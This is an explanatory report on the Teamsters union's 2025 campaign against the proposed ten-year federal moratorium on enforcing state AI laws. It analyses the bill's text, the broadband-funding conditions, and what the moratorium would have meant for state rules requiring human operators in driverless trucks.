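# The Teamsters' opposition to the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

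## What the moratorium would have done

The International Brotherhood of Teamsters is a union with 1.3 million members, many of them in trucking. In June 2025 it campaigned against a provision of the federal budget bill, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The union's main practical worry was that states would lose control over driverless trucks and cars. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025).

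The moratorium, as both camps called it, was a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state or local law. Congress often preempts local laws to replace them with one national standard, but the moratorium would have left state AI laws unenforced for a decade with no federal law in their place. Supporters thought differing state laws would be worse. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025). *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a one-page brief from the Republican majority on the Senate's commerce committee, added that no single state should set the rules for the whole country, and that conflicting state laws could cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

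### Why it was in a budget bill

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to reach a final vote. Bills that change spending, revenue or the debt limit can instead go through reconciliation, which limits debate time and so requires only a simple majority, according to Ballotpedia's *Budget reconciliation process in U.S. Congress*. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025, so they could pass the moratorium through reconciliation without Democratic votes.

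The Byrd rule limits that shortcut by keeping provisions without a real budget effect out of a reconciliation bill. The rule sets six tests for what counts as extraneous, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The test that mattered most here excludes a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy purpose. Any senator can object to a provision on these grounds. The presiding officer then rules on the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's adviser on procedure, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. A successful objection removes only the offending passage, so the moratorium's sponsors could try it without putting the whole bill at risk.

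The House version tied the moratorium to the budget by placing it in the same section as a $500 million appropriation for the Commerce Department to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* recounts that proponents argued state regulation might interfere with the spending, and that some observers doubted this justification. The connection was weak because the money was for federal systems, while the ban covered state laws on AI in every field. An opponents' memo on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, pointed out that states and private citizens enforce these laws against private companies, so the federal government would save nothing by suspending them. Even Moreno was unsure that the ban could get through Senate procedure.

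### The House text

In the version Congress published after the House vote, section 43201(c) of the bill, H.R. 1, would have barred states and localities from enforcing any law of their own "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". The ban would have lasted ten years from enactment.

The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but legislatures could still have passed them, and existing statutes would have stayed on the books. Some reports, including IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, said it would also have banned enacting AI laws, but the text used only the verb "enforce". Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, distinguished between enacting and enforcing in her *Summary of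 AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. She added that few legislatures would bother to adopt laws they could not enforce.

The ban's reach depended on its definitions. An "artificial intelligence system" was "any data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that runs on AI "in whole or in part", so a machine with one AI component would qualify. An "automated decision system" was any computational process built on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that "issues a simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, "to materially influence or replace human decision making". This second definition went well beyond what most people would call AI and would include a statistical formula that an insurer uses to sort applicants.

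Against this breadth stood the rule of construction, the part of the text that listed which state laws could still be enforced. It described four kinds:

- laws whose "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal obstacles to AI or help its deployment, or to streamline licensing, permitting, routing, zoning, procurement or reporting so that AI spreads more easily;
- laws that place on AI no "substantive design, performance, data-handling, documentation, civil liability, taxation, fee, or other requirement", unless the requirement comes from federal law, or from a generally applicable law that treats AI in the same manner as other systems with comparable functions;
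- laws that charge no fee and demand no bond, unless the charge is reasonable, reflects costs and falls equally on comparable systems without AI;
- any provision of a law, to the extent that breaking it carries a criminal penalty.

A generally applicable law is one that applies to everyone alike and does not single out AI. Consumer protection statutes are the usual example, and MultiState, a government-relations firm, expected them to survive along with anti-discrimination law. But the drafters joined the first three conditions with "and" and put "or" only before the fourth. Read literally, this meant that a law without a criminal penalty had to meet all three conditions to survive, and a consumer protection statute fails the first because it was not passed to promote AI. The sponsors probably did not intend this, but a court would have had to go against the wording to reach a milder reading.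 MultiState itself thought that the courts would have to decide which laws the moratorium blocked.

In their memo, the opponents raised another objection to the second item. They argued that AI usually replaces a person rather than an older machine, so there is no "comparable" system against which to measure equal treatment. They concluded that the exception would save no state laws. That goes too far, because simple rule-based software does some of the same jobs as AI. The objection is strongest where a computer replaces a person, such as a truck driver.

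This text was softer than the draft the House Energy and Commerce Committee worked from in May. That draft, *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025), barred enforcement of any law "regulating" the three technologies, without the phrase about interstate commerce or the exemption for criminal penalties. The committee approved the moratorium by 29 votes to 24, and on 22 May the full House passed the bill, with both additions, by 215 to 214.

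The interstate-commerce wording tied the ban to Congress's constitutional power over trade between the states, but this barely narrowed it, since hardly any commercial software stays within one state. The criminal exemption narrowed the ban more, though it could treat laws on the same subject differently. Cantwell's summary gives the example of sexually explicit deepfakes. A state could still prosecute people who spread them, but a victim might lose the right to sue under a state law written for that purpose. A third change removed the words "software" and "application" from the definition of an AI system. This would have had little effect, because the separate definition of an AI model already covered software.

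### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

In the Senate, the provision went to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. A plain ban was unlikely to survive the Byrd rule, so the committee needed to tie the moratorium to federal money more firmly than the House had. It chose the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion Biden-era fund meant to connect all Americans to the internet. Axios (2025) described the program in June as already delayed. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, runs it. By then the agency had "obligated" the money, formally committing a sum to each state, but had paid out very little.

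Cruz's first version appeared on 5 June. The Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces the text, which wrote the moratorium into the BEAD statute. It would have added $500 million to the program and let the program pay for AI infrastructure as well as broadband. After enactment, the NTIA could not have committed BEAD money to a state that broke the moratorium. Another clause would have let the agency take back grants from such a state, and Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) pointed out the next day that this included the states' existing grants.

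On its face, this version contained both a condition on the new $500 million and a direct ban, although Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) described the condition as replacing the House's ban. The prohibition still covered every "eligible entity", BEAD's term for a state or territory, whether or not it accepted more money. In *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), the Center for American Progress judged that this draft, too, amounted to standalone preemption and would probably have failed the Byrd rule.

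The exceptions also changed so that a requirement under a generally applicable law, "such as a body of common law", no longer had to treat AI and comparable systems the same way. This addressed part of the opponents' complaint, because most injury suits are based on common law, which is made by judges. But "and" still joined the conditions, and the coalition's copy of the text contains no exemption for criminal penalties.

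By 23 June the parliamentarian had approved a reworked version that called the moratorium a "temporary pause", as Axios reported in *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025). It would still last ten years. The committee published the text on 25 June. The most important change limited the prohibition to any state or locality "to which amounts made available under this section are obligated" after the bill became law. The House version would have bound every state, but under the revised Senate version a state that declined the money could go on enforcing its AI laws.

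Cruz's committee emphasized that the pause was voluntary, and its one-page brief denied that it was a federal mandate. To receive part of the $500 million, a state would have to accept the pause and buy its AI infrastructure on terms at least as cheap as those in bulk contracts that the NTIA would negotiate with $25 million of the total. The committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* also stated that a participating state would keep its "tech-neutral" laws, such as those on consumer protection and intellectual property.

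### The dispute over the $42 billion

How free a state was to refuse depended on how much money it would lose. The $475 million left after the contract money comes to $9.5 million per state if shared equally among all fifty. Utah's existing BEAD grant alone was $317 million. A state might well give up $9.5 million to keep its AI laws, as MultiState observed, but giving up a grant the size of Utah's would be a much bigger sacrifice.

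Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the larger sum was still at stake. One clause, she noted, let the NTIA withdraw grants from a state out of compliance, and once the agency granted that money again, the pause would apply to it. The bar on funding covered money under "this section", which she read as the entire BEAD statute. In her reading, it also covered money on its way to the internet providers and contractors who would build the networks, and no state had yet committed funds to them. Every state in the program would also have to certify compliance, including those that wanted none of the new money. By her account, the provision would freeze $317 million for Utah, which requires businesses to disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI.

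The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, read the text in much the same way. It also cited a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would have administered the pause. Lutnick wrote that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", which an optional program could do only if every state joined.

In *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, agreed with Cruz that the bar on funding applied only to new money. But they found that the clawback clause "clearly and unambiguously" applied to all $42.45 billion. A state that accepted even a small share of the $500 million and later broke the pause, perhaps unintentionally, could lose its whole broadband grant. A state that took nothing was safer, but the department could still withdraw its old grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, and attach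 the pause when it granted the money again.

Their reading is the most persuasive of the three because it accounts for the limit the committee wrote into the prohibition, under which a state outside the pause could not violate it. Cantwell's best reply was that the certification duty would have given a hostile NTIA a chance to reject a state's paperwork and hold up its money. Bullock and Arnold raised another risk that had been neglected in the argument over broadband. Private companies could probably sue to stop a participating state from enforcing its AI laws, whatever the Commerce Department did. Courts had allowed such suits under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act.

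On 26 June Bloomberg reported that the parliamentarian had advised Cruz to rewrite the passage because it might break the rules after all, as the Center for American Progress noted in an update to its article. A new draft followed on 27 June. The center said this draft dealt with nearly every problem it had raised about the older money, although one phrase in the appropriation, "In addition to any amounts otherwise appropriated to the Program", might still have covered the full fund. Because the center was a critic of the measure, its assessment is good evidence that the threat to the $42 billion had shrunk a great deal by the last weekend of June. A state that wanted to keep enforcing its AI laws could most likely have done so by giving up its share of the $500 million.

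## What the Teamsters argued and how they lobbied

The Teamsters' public campaign against the moratorium appears to have begun on 25 June 2025, the day Cruz's committee published its revised text. The House had passed its version more than a month earlier, and the Senate vote was six days away. Three Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson, had already declared their opposition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025). If every Democrat voted to remove the provision, opponents needed one more Republican for a majority.

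### The campaign

Sean O'Brien, the union's general president, wrote to senators and posted the letter on X that morning, Reuters reported (Godoy, 2025, *Teamsters president urges Congress to scrap AI state law ban*). He called the measure "a disaster for communities and working people". In the post, he warned of "no state oversight of driverless trucks, AI surveillance, or job-killing automation", according to the Dallas Express (2025). Cantwell attached the letter to a press release the same day.

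Also on 25 June, Fox News published an op-ed by O'Brien (2025), *'Big, beautiful' bill could give a free pass for Big Tech*. The outlet and the argument both suggest that he was writing for Republican senators. He called the moratorium an attack on states' rights and told senators that they could not claim to support those rights and then put Silicon Valley in charge of the country. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that other opponents, with the same audience in mind, planned to advertise on Fox News streaming and Newsmax.

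O'Brien had some standing with Republicans. He spoke at their national convention in 2024, which startled Democrats, and then grew closer to President Trump. The union's political action committee gave nearly $70,000 to Republicans in roughly the first seven months of 2025, according to *Teamsters Doles Out Cash to GOP Candidates* (Pack, 2025). That is a small sum in federal politics, but the committee had given only to Democrats for about two decades before the previous election cycle.

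The union's email campaign, *Stop the Big Tech Power Grab*, also asked supporters to urge their senators to oppose the moratorium and support an amendment to remove it. Besides the risk to jobs, the appeal mentioned state laws that protect children online and people's rights in their own likeness. Those laws mattered to Blackburn, who was defending Tennessee's musicians against AI imitation.

The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen (BLET), a rail union affiliated with the Teamsters, joined the lobbying. BLET warned its members that the moratorium could stop states from passing safety laws on railroad technology that uses AI. The two unions also wanted to change the bill's tax break for overtime pay, because it covered only workers under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal law on wages and hours, which generally does not apply to railroad workers.

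In both cases the unions were trying to amend the bill rather than defeat it. The AFL-CIO (2025), the country's largest federation of unions, had told senators on 18 June that the moratorium was one of many reasons to oppose the legislation. O'Brien instead asked them to "improve the bill" by striking one provision, which a Republican who wanted the tax cuts could agree to.

Federal disclosure forms add little about the scale of the Teamsters' lobbying against the moratorium. The union's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the second quarter lists "Reconciliation legislation" and "Commercial motor vehicle automation" among its lobbying topics, but does not name the moratorium. "Reconciliation legislation" could refer to the AI provision, the overtime rule or both. The union continued to lobby on overtime after the bill passed, and its *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the third quarter lists a "No Tax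 on Overtime for All Workers Act".

### Jobs and safety

O'Brien began his argument with how automation would affect his members. His op-ed described driverless trucks, delivery drones and fully automated warehouses and ports, with freight crossing state lines "without a single worker involved". He added that AI was already automating office work in finance and law, and that criminals were using it for fraud. He did not estimate how many jobs were at risk or how dangerous the vehicles were.

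The union made a fuller case a year later in the *Testimony of Cole Scandaglia* (2026), which Scandaglia, a Teamsters lobbyist, gave to a Senate subcommittee on 9 June. He said that driving trucks and delivery routes was the most common job for American men without a college degree, although the Pew article he cited was about young workers. His stronger argument was that companies buy autonomous vehicles mainly to eliminate labor costs, so they would have no reason to stop at automating a small part of the industry. He also doubted that any new jobs would match the old ones in pay and benefits.

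Supporters of the moratorium replied that AI would make the country richer. A business coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote to Senate leaders on 9 June that AI could contribute $15.7 trillion to the global economy by 2030 and create "high-paying jobs". Cruz said light regulation of earlier technologies had promoted American innovation and jobs. But the $15.7 trillion is a worldwide estimate for all AI, and it does not show how much state laws would reduce that growth or whether a truck driver who lost his job would share in it.

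Neither side had much evidence on safety. Aurora Innovation had recently begun running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston and reported that they had covered just over 1,200 miles without incident, which is much too short a distance to establish a safety record. Robert Mele, a Teamsters leader in Houston, objected that the trucks could not drive in most bad weather. That was a reason to restrict them, but engineers might solve the problem within the moratorium's ten years.

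### State laws and the patchwork

The union also argued that states were already dealing with these risks. O'Brien pointed to bills from both parties on AI surveillance, driverless vehicles and workplace automation, and in his letter he described technology companies as operating in an "unregulated void". Some Republicans criticized Congress more directly. According to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025), Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia called it irresponsible to restrict states while no federal AI law existed. Blackburn said that Congress had "proven incapable" of passing laws to protect people online, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation (2025).

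The Chamber's coalition saw this state activity as the problem. It counted more than 1,000 state and local AI bills in 2025 and predicted that small businesses would suffer most because they could not afford to keep up with the different rules. It also argued that strict states would in effect regulate the others, since a company that sells one product nationwide must design it to satisfy the strictest law. A moratorium, it argued, would give Congress time to write national rules.

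The figure of 1,000 overstates the burden because it counts proposed bills, most of which never become law. The point about strict states is better, since one state's voters can impose burdens on another's. The argument that a moratorium would give Congress time is weaker, because the moratorium set no deadline for a federal law, and companies already free of state AI rules would have had less reason to ask for one.

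Frazier and Thierer (2025) gave a different reply in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, arguing that there was no void to begin with. They wrote for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, and listed existing laws that would still apply to AI, including those on civil rights, deceptive practices and defective products. This assumes that courts would have read the rule of construction generously, despite its awkward drafting. If courts had done so, a family could still have sued the maker of a driverless truck after a crash.

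But the union was concerned about jobs as well as safety. A product-liability suit doesn't help a driver whose employer replaces him with a truck that works as designed. To protect his job, a state would need a rule aimed at automated vehicles, such as a requirement to keep a person aboard, and that rule would not be a generally applicable law because it singles out AI. Frazier and Thierer's answer therefore addresses many of the injuries that AI might cause, but not the loss of jobs.

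### Local control and interstate commerce

O'Brien wrote in his letter that the provision "extinguishes local control" and prevents citizens from making choices at the local or state level. In the op-ed, he called it one of the largest federal takeovers of state power in American history.

Supporters answered that the Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, said he was leaning toward the moratorium for this reason. He compared AI to agriculture, where he saw a general problem with every state passing different laws. Frazier and Thierer cited three precedents. In 1978 Congress barred states from regulating airline fares and routes, and in 1994 it ended state economic regulation of trucking companies. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped certain state taxes on electronic commerce without putting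 a federal tax in their place.

These examples show that Congress could lawfully do what the union objected to and had done something similar in the union's own industry. They are less useful for judging whether it should, because economic regulation of trucking concerned matters such as prices and routes, whereas the Teamsters wanted states to decide whether a vehicle was safe to operate and who had to be inside it.

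The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is nevertheless a strong one in trucking. If one state requires a driver and its neighbor does not, a driverless truck has to stop at the border and pick somebody up. Commerce Secretary Lutnick promised that the bill would solve such problems with "a single national standard for AI", but the bill contained no standard. It would have let the truck cross without a driver by preventing both states from enforcing AI rules against it, and Congress would not have decided whether that was safe.

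Cruz also argued that his revised version left the choice with the states, since they could refuse the new money. This partly answered the objection about local control, but it did not help workers in a state that took the money, because the pause would then have bound that state's cities and counties too.

### Who would gain

O'Brien attributed the moratorium to money and aggressive lobbying by companies that use AI to eliminate jobs. "This isn't policy. It's a payoff," he wrote. *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, a page by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, quotes a passage of the letter that accuses Congress of giving special treatment "to a select few".

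Technology companies lobbied for the moratorium. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, contacted Senate offices and used targeted emails, calls and texts. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* includes endorsements from two large technology trade associations. But it also includes statements from manufacturers, retailers and conservative groups such as Americans for Prosperity, and the Meat Institute and dozens of local chambers of commerce signed the Chamber's letter. Many of these businesses expected to buy AI rather than sell it. The AI industry was also divided. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote an op-ed against the moratorium.

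"Big Tech" was therefore too narrow a description of the provision's backers. A broader description would still have fit O'Brien's argument, because the savings on wages would go to employers who buy AI.

Supporters of the moratorium emphasized competition with China. Cruz said that any Republican who voted to strip the provision would be giving "a massive gift to communist China". Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the technology industry, warned that state-by-state rules would slow the country down in the AI race. This argument is about who builds the most capable AI, so it has more to do with laws on AI developers than with the laws the Teamsters had in mind. State limits on how warehouses monitor their workers, for example, would be unlikely to decide that race.

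### How accurately the union described the bill

O'Brien wrote in the op-ed that the moratorium would "block every U.S. state from passing laws" on AI or automation. The text barred states only from enforcing such laws, though this makes little practical difference because a law that nobody can enforce protects no one. He also didn't mention that the ban would have suspended existing laws, which would have helped his case. The AFL-CIO had correctly referred to enforcement a week earlier. Supporters of the moratorium could be careless about this too, as when Frazier and Thierer wrote at one point that it would prevent states from "making or enforcing" AI rules.

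The phrase "every state" matters more. It was true of the House bill, which the op-ed described, but the revised Senate text bound only the states that took new money. In its email campaign, the union told supporters without qualification that the Senate bill "prohibits states from regulating" AI for ten years. After 25 June it should have added that a state could decline the money. It could fairly have said, as Cantwell did, that the existing broadband grants might put pressure on states to accept.

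BLET told its members that the ban covered "autonomous vehicles" as well as AI. The bill did not name autonomous vehicles, so whether the ban covered them depended on how courts would read its definitions.

### The union's support for federal rules

The union's appeal to local control conflicts somewhat with its record on autonomous vehicles, for which it had sought national rules for years. In July 2023 the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which later approved the moratorium, held a hearing on two bills. In his statement, published by the Teamsters (2023), O'Brien called one of them, the SELF DRIVE Act, "reckless" and said it continued a trend of laws "written by and for Big Tech". He praised a rival proposal from Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, because it would create a federal safety framework with "binding, enforceable requirements". He also wanted Congress to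 regulate how companies operate commercial vehicles and to address the effects on workers.

Scandaglia repeated the request in 2026. He told senators that the only requirement specific to autonomous vehicles was a federal order to report serious accidents, and he asked for binding rules that went beyond letting manufacturers certify themselves. To support this, he cited the history of trucking, in which states began passing truck safety laws as early as 1913 and Congress followed with the Motor Carrier Act in 1935. On this account, state laws are a first step toward federal regulation, which is a good reason not to suspend them before Congress has acted.

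None of this commits the union to supporting federal rules that would override stricter state ones. Its clearest statement on that point came in May 2026, when O'Brien commended a House surface transportation bill for establishing an autonomous vehicle framework "for state and local governments to build upon" (Teamsters, 2026). He was describing a federal minimum that states could exceed. The moratorium, by contrast, would have restricted the states without setting any minimum.

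The Teamsters' other main demand, that Congress bar self-driving trucks from replacing commercial drivers, leaves much less room for local choice. Hawley endorsed it at the union's convention in Las Vegas in June 2026, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda*. Such a law would apply in Texas, where Aurora's trucks were already running and bills to require a human operator had died in the legislature. Texas voters could not opt out of it, just as California voters could not have opted out of the House moratorium.

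The union's objection in 2025 is therefore best understood as opposition to preemption without protective federal rules. It was willing to let Congress overrule states that wanted fewer protections for drivers, but not states that wanted more. The union sincerely cared about states' rights only to that extent, but they were also the argument most likely to persuade the Republican senators whose votes it needed.

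## Whether the ban would have reached state rules on driverless vehicles

H.R. 1 never mentioned driverless vehicles, so whether its moratorium would have blocked state rules on them, the Teamsters' main practical worry, depended on how courts would read the bill's definitions. In the spring of 2025, the union was backing bills in at least five states that would have required a human aboard some or all autonomous vehicles.

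### The union's state bills

Texas was the most pressing case, because Aurora's trucks had just started running between Dallas and Houston with nobody inside. This was the first commercial self-driving service with heavy trucks on public roads, according to CCJ's *Texas proposes driverless truck ban as Uber Freight, Hirschbach partnership takes off*, and Aurora planned to extend it to El Paso and Phoenix by the end of the year. House Bill 4402 would have required every automated commercial vehicle to carry a licensed person able to take over all of the driving. Ordinary cars could still have driven themselves under the introduced text, the Texas Legislature's *Texas House Bill HB4402* (2025). The House transportation committee approved the bill on 7 May, but it did not get past the committee that schedules floor votes, according to Plural Policy's *HB 4402* (2025).

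Senate Bill 2425 would have required companies to obtain state authorization for driverless operation and confirmed that an automated vehicle needs no licensed human driver, as the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) explains. The Dallas Express described it as a second human-operator bill, which is close to the opposite of what it would have done. The Senate passed it in April, but it died in the House in late May. The legislature instead passed SB 2807, which included a similar scheme and so confirmed the permission that the Teamsters had wanted to take away.

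The union came closer to success in Colorado, where legislators passed HB 25-1122 by 55 to 9 and 27 to 8. The bill would have banned automated driving systems in commercial vehicles unless a licensed commercial driver was aboard to monitor the system and intervene. The fine would have been $1,000 for a first offense, doubling with each further one, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Motor Vehicle* (2025). Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 30 May, saying it "would risk undermining a process that is currently working", according to Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*.

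California's AB 33 would have required a human safety operator in any autonomous vehicle delivering commercial goods to a home or business, with fines starting at $10,000. The Assembly passed it 57 to 7, according to Cecilia Aguiar-Curry's office (2025), but in September a senator had it moved to the inactive file. Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed two similar bills. California did have a stricter rule in force that kept heavy driverless trucks off its roads. Companies could test and deploy autonomous vehicles only if the vehicles weighed less than 10,001 pounds.

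Nevada's SB 395 covered trucks and buses over 26,000 pounds. According to Safety+Health's *Nevada bill would require human operators in autonomous trucks and buses*, the operator would have needed a commercial license, training in how to shut the vehicle off, and a seat within reach of the manual controls. The Massachusetts bill, S.2393/H.3669, was the broadest of the five because it required a human operator in every autonomous vehicle, including robotaxis. The bill was still in committee in August 2025, when The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* noted that it would effectively forbid truly driverless rides.

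When the Senate voted on the moratorium, the union's requirement had failed for the year in Texas and Colorado and was still a bill in California and Massachusetts. The moratorium threatened both the union's chance of winning such laws later and California's weight limit, which already did more for truck drivers than AB 33 would have.

### A human-operator requirement under the text

Suppose a state had enacted a law like Colorado's, requiring a trained human in every heavy autonomous truck, and the House version of the moratorium had then taken effect.

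A driverless truck's driving system would almost certainly have counted as an "artificial intelligence system", because the bill treated AI as technology that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and the system predicts where nearby cars will go and decides when to brake. It is less clear that it would have counted as an "automated decision system", but meeting one definition was enough. The phrase about interstate commerce would have given a state little protection, because although Aurora's first route lay entirely inside Texas, the company was preparing to use the same technology in Arizona.

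Colorado could have argued that its law regulated how trucking companies staff their vehicles, not the AI. The wording would have made this difficult, because it prohibited using an automated driving system unless the company met a condition. Opponents of these bills also said they restricted the technology. In *Letter in Opposition to NV Senate Bill 395*, Greenhut wrote for the R Street Institute that requiring a human operator "undermines the entire purpose of autonomous vehicles". Such a requirement removes the main commercial reason to buy an autonomous vehicle, so it limits the technology in the ordinary sense of the word.

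None of the moratorium's exceptions for noncriminal laws would have protected a state law requiring a human operator for automated trucks. Such a law would not have promoted AI, and it would have placed a requirement on automated trucks that came neither from federal law nor from a generally applicable law. It would have met the condition on fees, since it charged none, but that cannot have been enough by itself, because then every state AI law without a fee would have survived and the moratorium would have done almost nothing. The most sensible reading is that states could enforce a law that promoted AI, or one that placed neither special requirements nor special fees on it.

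The House-passed bill exempted laws with criminal penalties, so a state could have made it a misdemeanor to send out a heavy truck without a trained person aboard and continued to enforce that rule. The administrative fines in AB 33 would not have qualified. The Senate draft of 5 June had no such exemption, so this approach would not have worked under that text.

A state might also have tried to require a licensed driver in every heavy truck, automated or not. Such a law looks generally applicable, but the House text also called for a comparable system without AI, and in a conventional truck a human driver fills that role. The law would have been more likely to survive under the Senate drafts, which dropped the comparison. A company could still have objected that the law changed nothing for conventional trucks and was in substance aimed at AI, and a court could have ruled for either side.

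### Permissive laws and speed limits

Texas's SB 2807 is a useful test of the first exception because it permits driverless trucks and sets conditions on them. It confirms that an automated vehicle needs no licensed human driver. A company that carries goods or passengers without a human driver must get authorization from the state's motor vehicle department and give the police a plan for how emergency crews should handle the vehicle. The vehicle must carry insurance and be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, if its driving system fails. The department can suspend or restrict a company whose vehicles have caused serious injury or are likely to, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) of the final bill.

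A state's permission for driverless trucks removes a legal obstacle to AI, as the first exception described. The conditions on that permission are performance and documentation requirements on AI, which the second exception disallowed. A court that judged the statute as a whole might have found that its "primary purpose and effect" was to help deployment and let the conditions stand. A court that judged each provision separately would have kept the permission and suspended the conditions, so the state would have lost its power to take the trucks off the road.

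Even then, the House version would have exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties. SB 2807 makes it a misdemeanor to run a commercial driverless vehicle without the authorization or the emergency plan, so prosecutors could have kept enforcing those two duties. The department's power to suspend a company is administrative, so the exemption would not have covered it.

An ordinary speed limit is an easier case. It applies no matter who or what is driving, so a court would probably have held that it does not regulate AI. The opponents' memo on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, however, predicted that a company could direct a car to drive 90 miles an hour through a school zone and be immune from state speeding laws because an AI system would have made the decision.

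Read literally, the exceptions give this claim some support, since no legislature sets speed limits to promote AI. But courts try to avoid absurd results, and the more sensible reading would exempt speed limits as generally applicable laws. They apply equally to cars using conventional cruise control, a comparable system. The criminal exemption, which was missing from the May draft that the memo reprinted, would also have protected speeding laws wherever speeding is a crime.

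The opponents had a better case on enforcement. A police officer who stops a speeding truck normally tickets the driver, and a driverless truck has none. Under SB 2807, the driving system counts as the operator, and the citation goes to the vehicle's owner or the authorized company. That rule applies only to automated vehicles, so the moratorium might have suspended it while leaving the speed limit in force. The state would then have had to argue in court over whom it could fine for speeding.

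### The published readings

MultiState listed laws on testing and deploying autonomous vehicles among those that "seem likely to be prohibited". It was slightly more certain about Colorado's general AI law, which it said the moratorium would "almost certainly" block. That difference is reasonable, since a state could at least argue that a vehicle rule regulates trucking.

In *Policy analysis*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Zweifel-Keegan concluded that the ban in the May draft appeared designed to spare any technology-neutral law and to reach only rules that treat AI differently from other technical systems. Frazier and Thierer made a similar argument for R Street. Their argument answers the memo's claim about speeding, but it does not contradict MultiState's reading, because a human-operator requirement is not technology-neutral.

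Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led the House's task force on AI, told a House subcommittee on 26 June 2025 that the pause would allow more self-driving vehicles onto roads across the country, according to Bloomberg Government's *Self-Driving Cars Seen Benefiting From AI Rule Pause in Tax Bill* (2025). His remark would not have bound a court, but it shows that the union was not alone in expecting the moratorium to affect driverless vehicles, though Obernolte considered the effect a benefit.

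Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which campaigns for stricter road safety laws, also thought that state rules were at risk. In *Advocates Urges You to Oppose the AI Moratorium Language*, Chase opposed the House text, the Senate text and the compromise of 29 June. Her main argument was that no minimum federal standard governs how well an automated driving system performs. She also cited the 40,901 people who died on American roads in 2023. That figure is weaker evidence for her position, because humans do nearly all of the driving on those roads, and companies that build autonomous vehicles cite the same deaths to argue for replacing human drivers.

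Cantwell's summary of the affected state laws covered chatbots, rents, deepfakes, political advertising and musicians' voices, but not vehicles. She introduced her list as "some examples", so leaving out vehicle rules does not mean she thought they were exempt. She more likely chose statutes that were already in force and would persuade undecided senators.

The House bill's text supports MultiState's reading. A law requiring a human operator in autonomous trucks would probably have been unenforceable unless it carried a criminal penalty, and so would California's weight limit. Ordinary traffic laws would probably have survived, but it was unclear whether safety conditions on driverless testing would have.

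After 25 June this conclusion held only for states that took the new broadband money. California would have had to decide whether its share was worth giving up its ban on heavy driverless trucks and all its other AI laws. State officials would have made that choice, and the union could not count on them because Governors Polis and Newsom had both vetoed human-operator bills.

Congress could also have dealt with driverless trucks directly. In 2025 Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, introduced a House bill to preempt state laws that require a human occupant in an automated commercial vehicle. Because the bill specified the vehicles and the kind of state law, it left courts far less to interpret than the moratorium would have.

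### State disputes since the vote

The moratorium's defeat left these decisions with the states, where the union has since had mixed results. It has been most successful at stopping bills. By May 2026, labor groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO had helped stall bills to expand the use of autonomous vehicles in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026).

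Stalling a bill to legalize driverless trucks helps the Teamsters only if the state can enforce its existing restrictions. Under the moratorium, a state could have refused to legalize the trucks and still been unable to keep them out. State authority therefore mattered to the Teamsters even where they had no prospect of passing a law of their own.

Enacting a human-operator requirement has been harder. Colorado's legislature approved one again in May 2026, by 59 to 4 in the House and 27 to 8 in the Senate. The sponsors had made this version more cautious by having it expire in 2031, after the head of the state patrol reported on whether it had made highways safer. The governor vetoed it on 28 May, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026) records.

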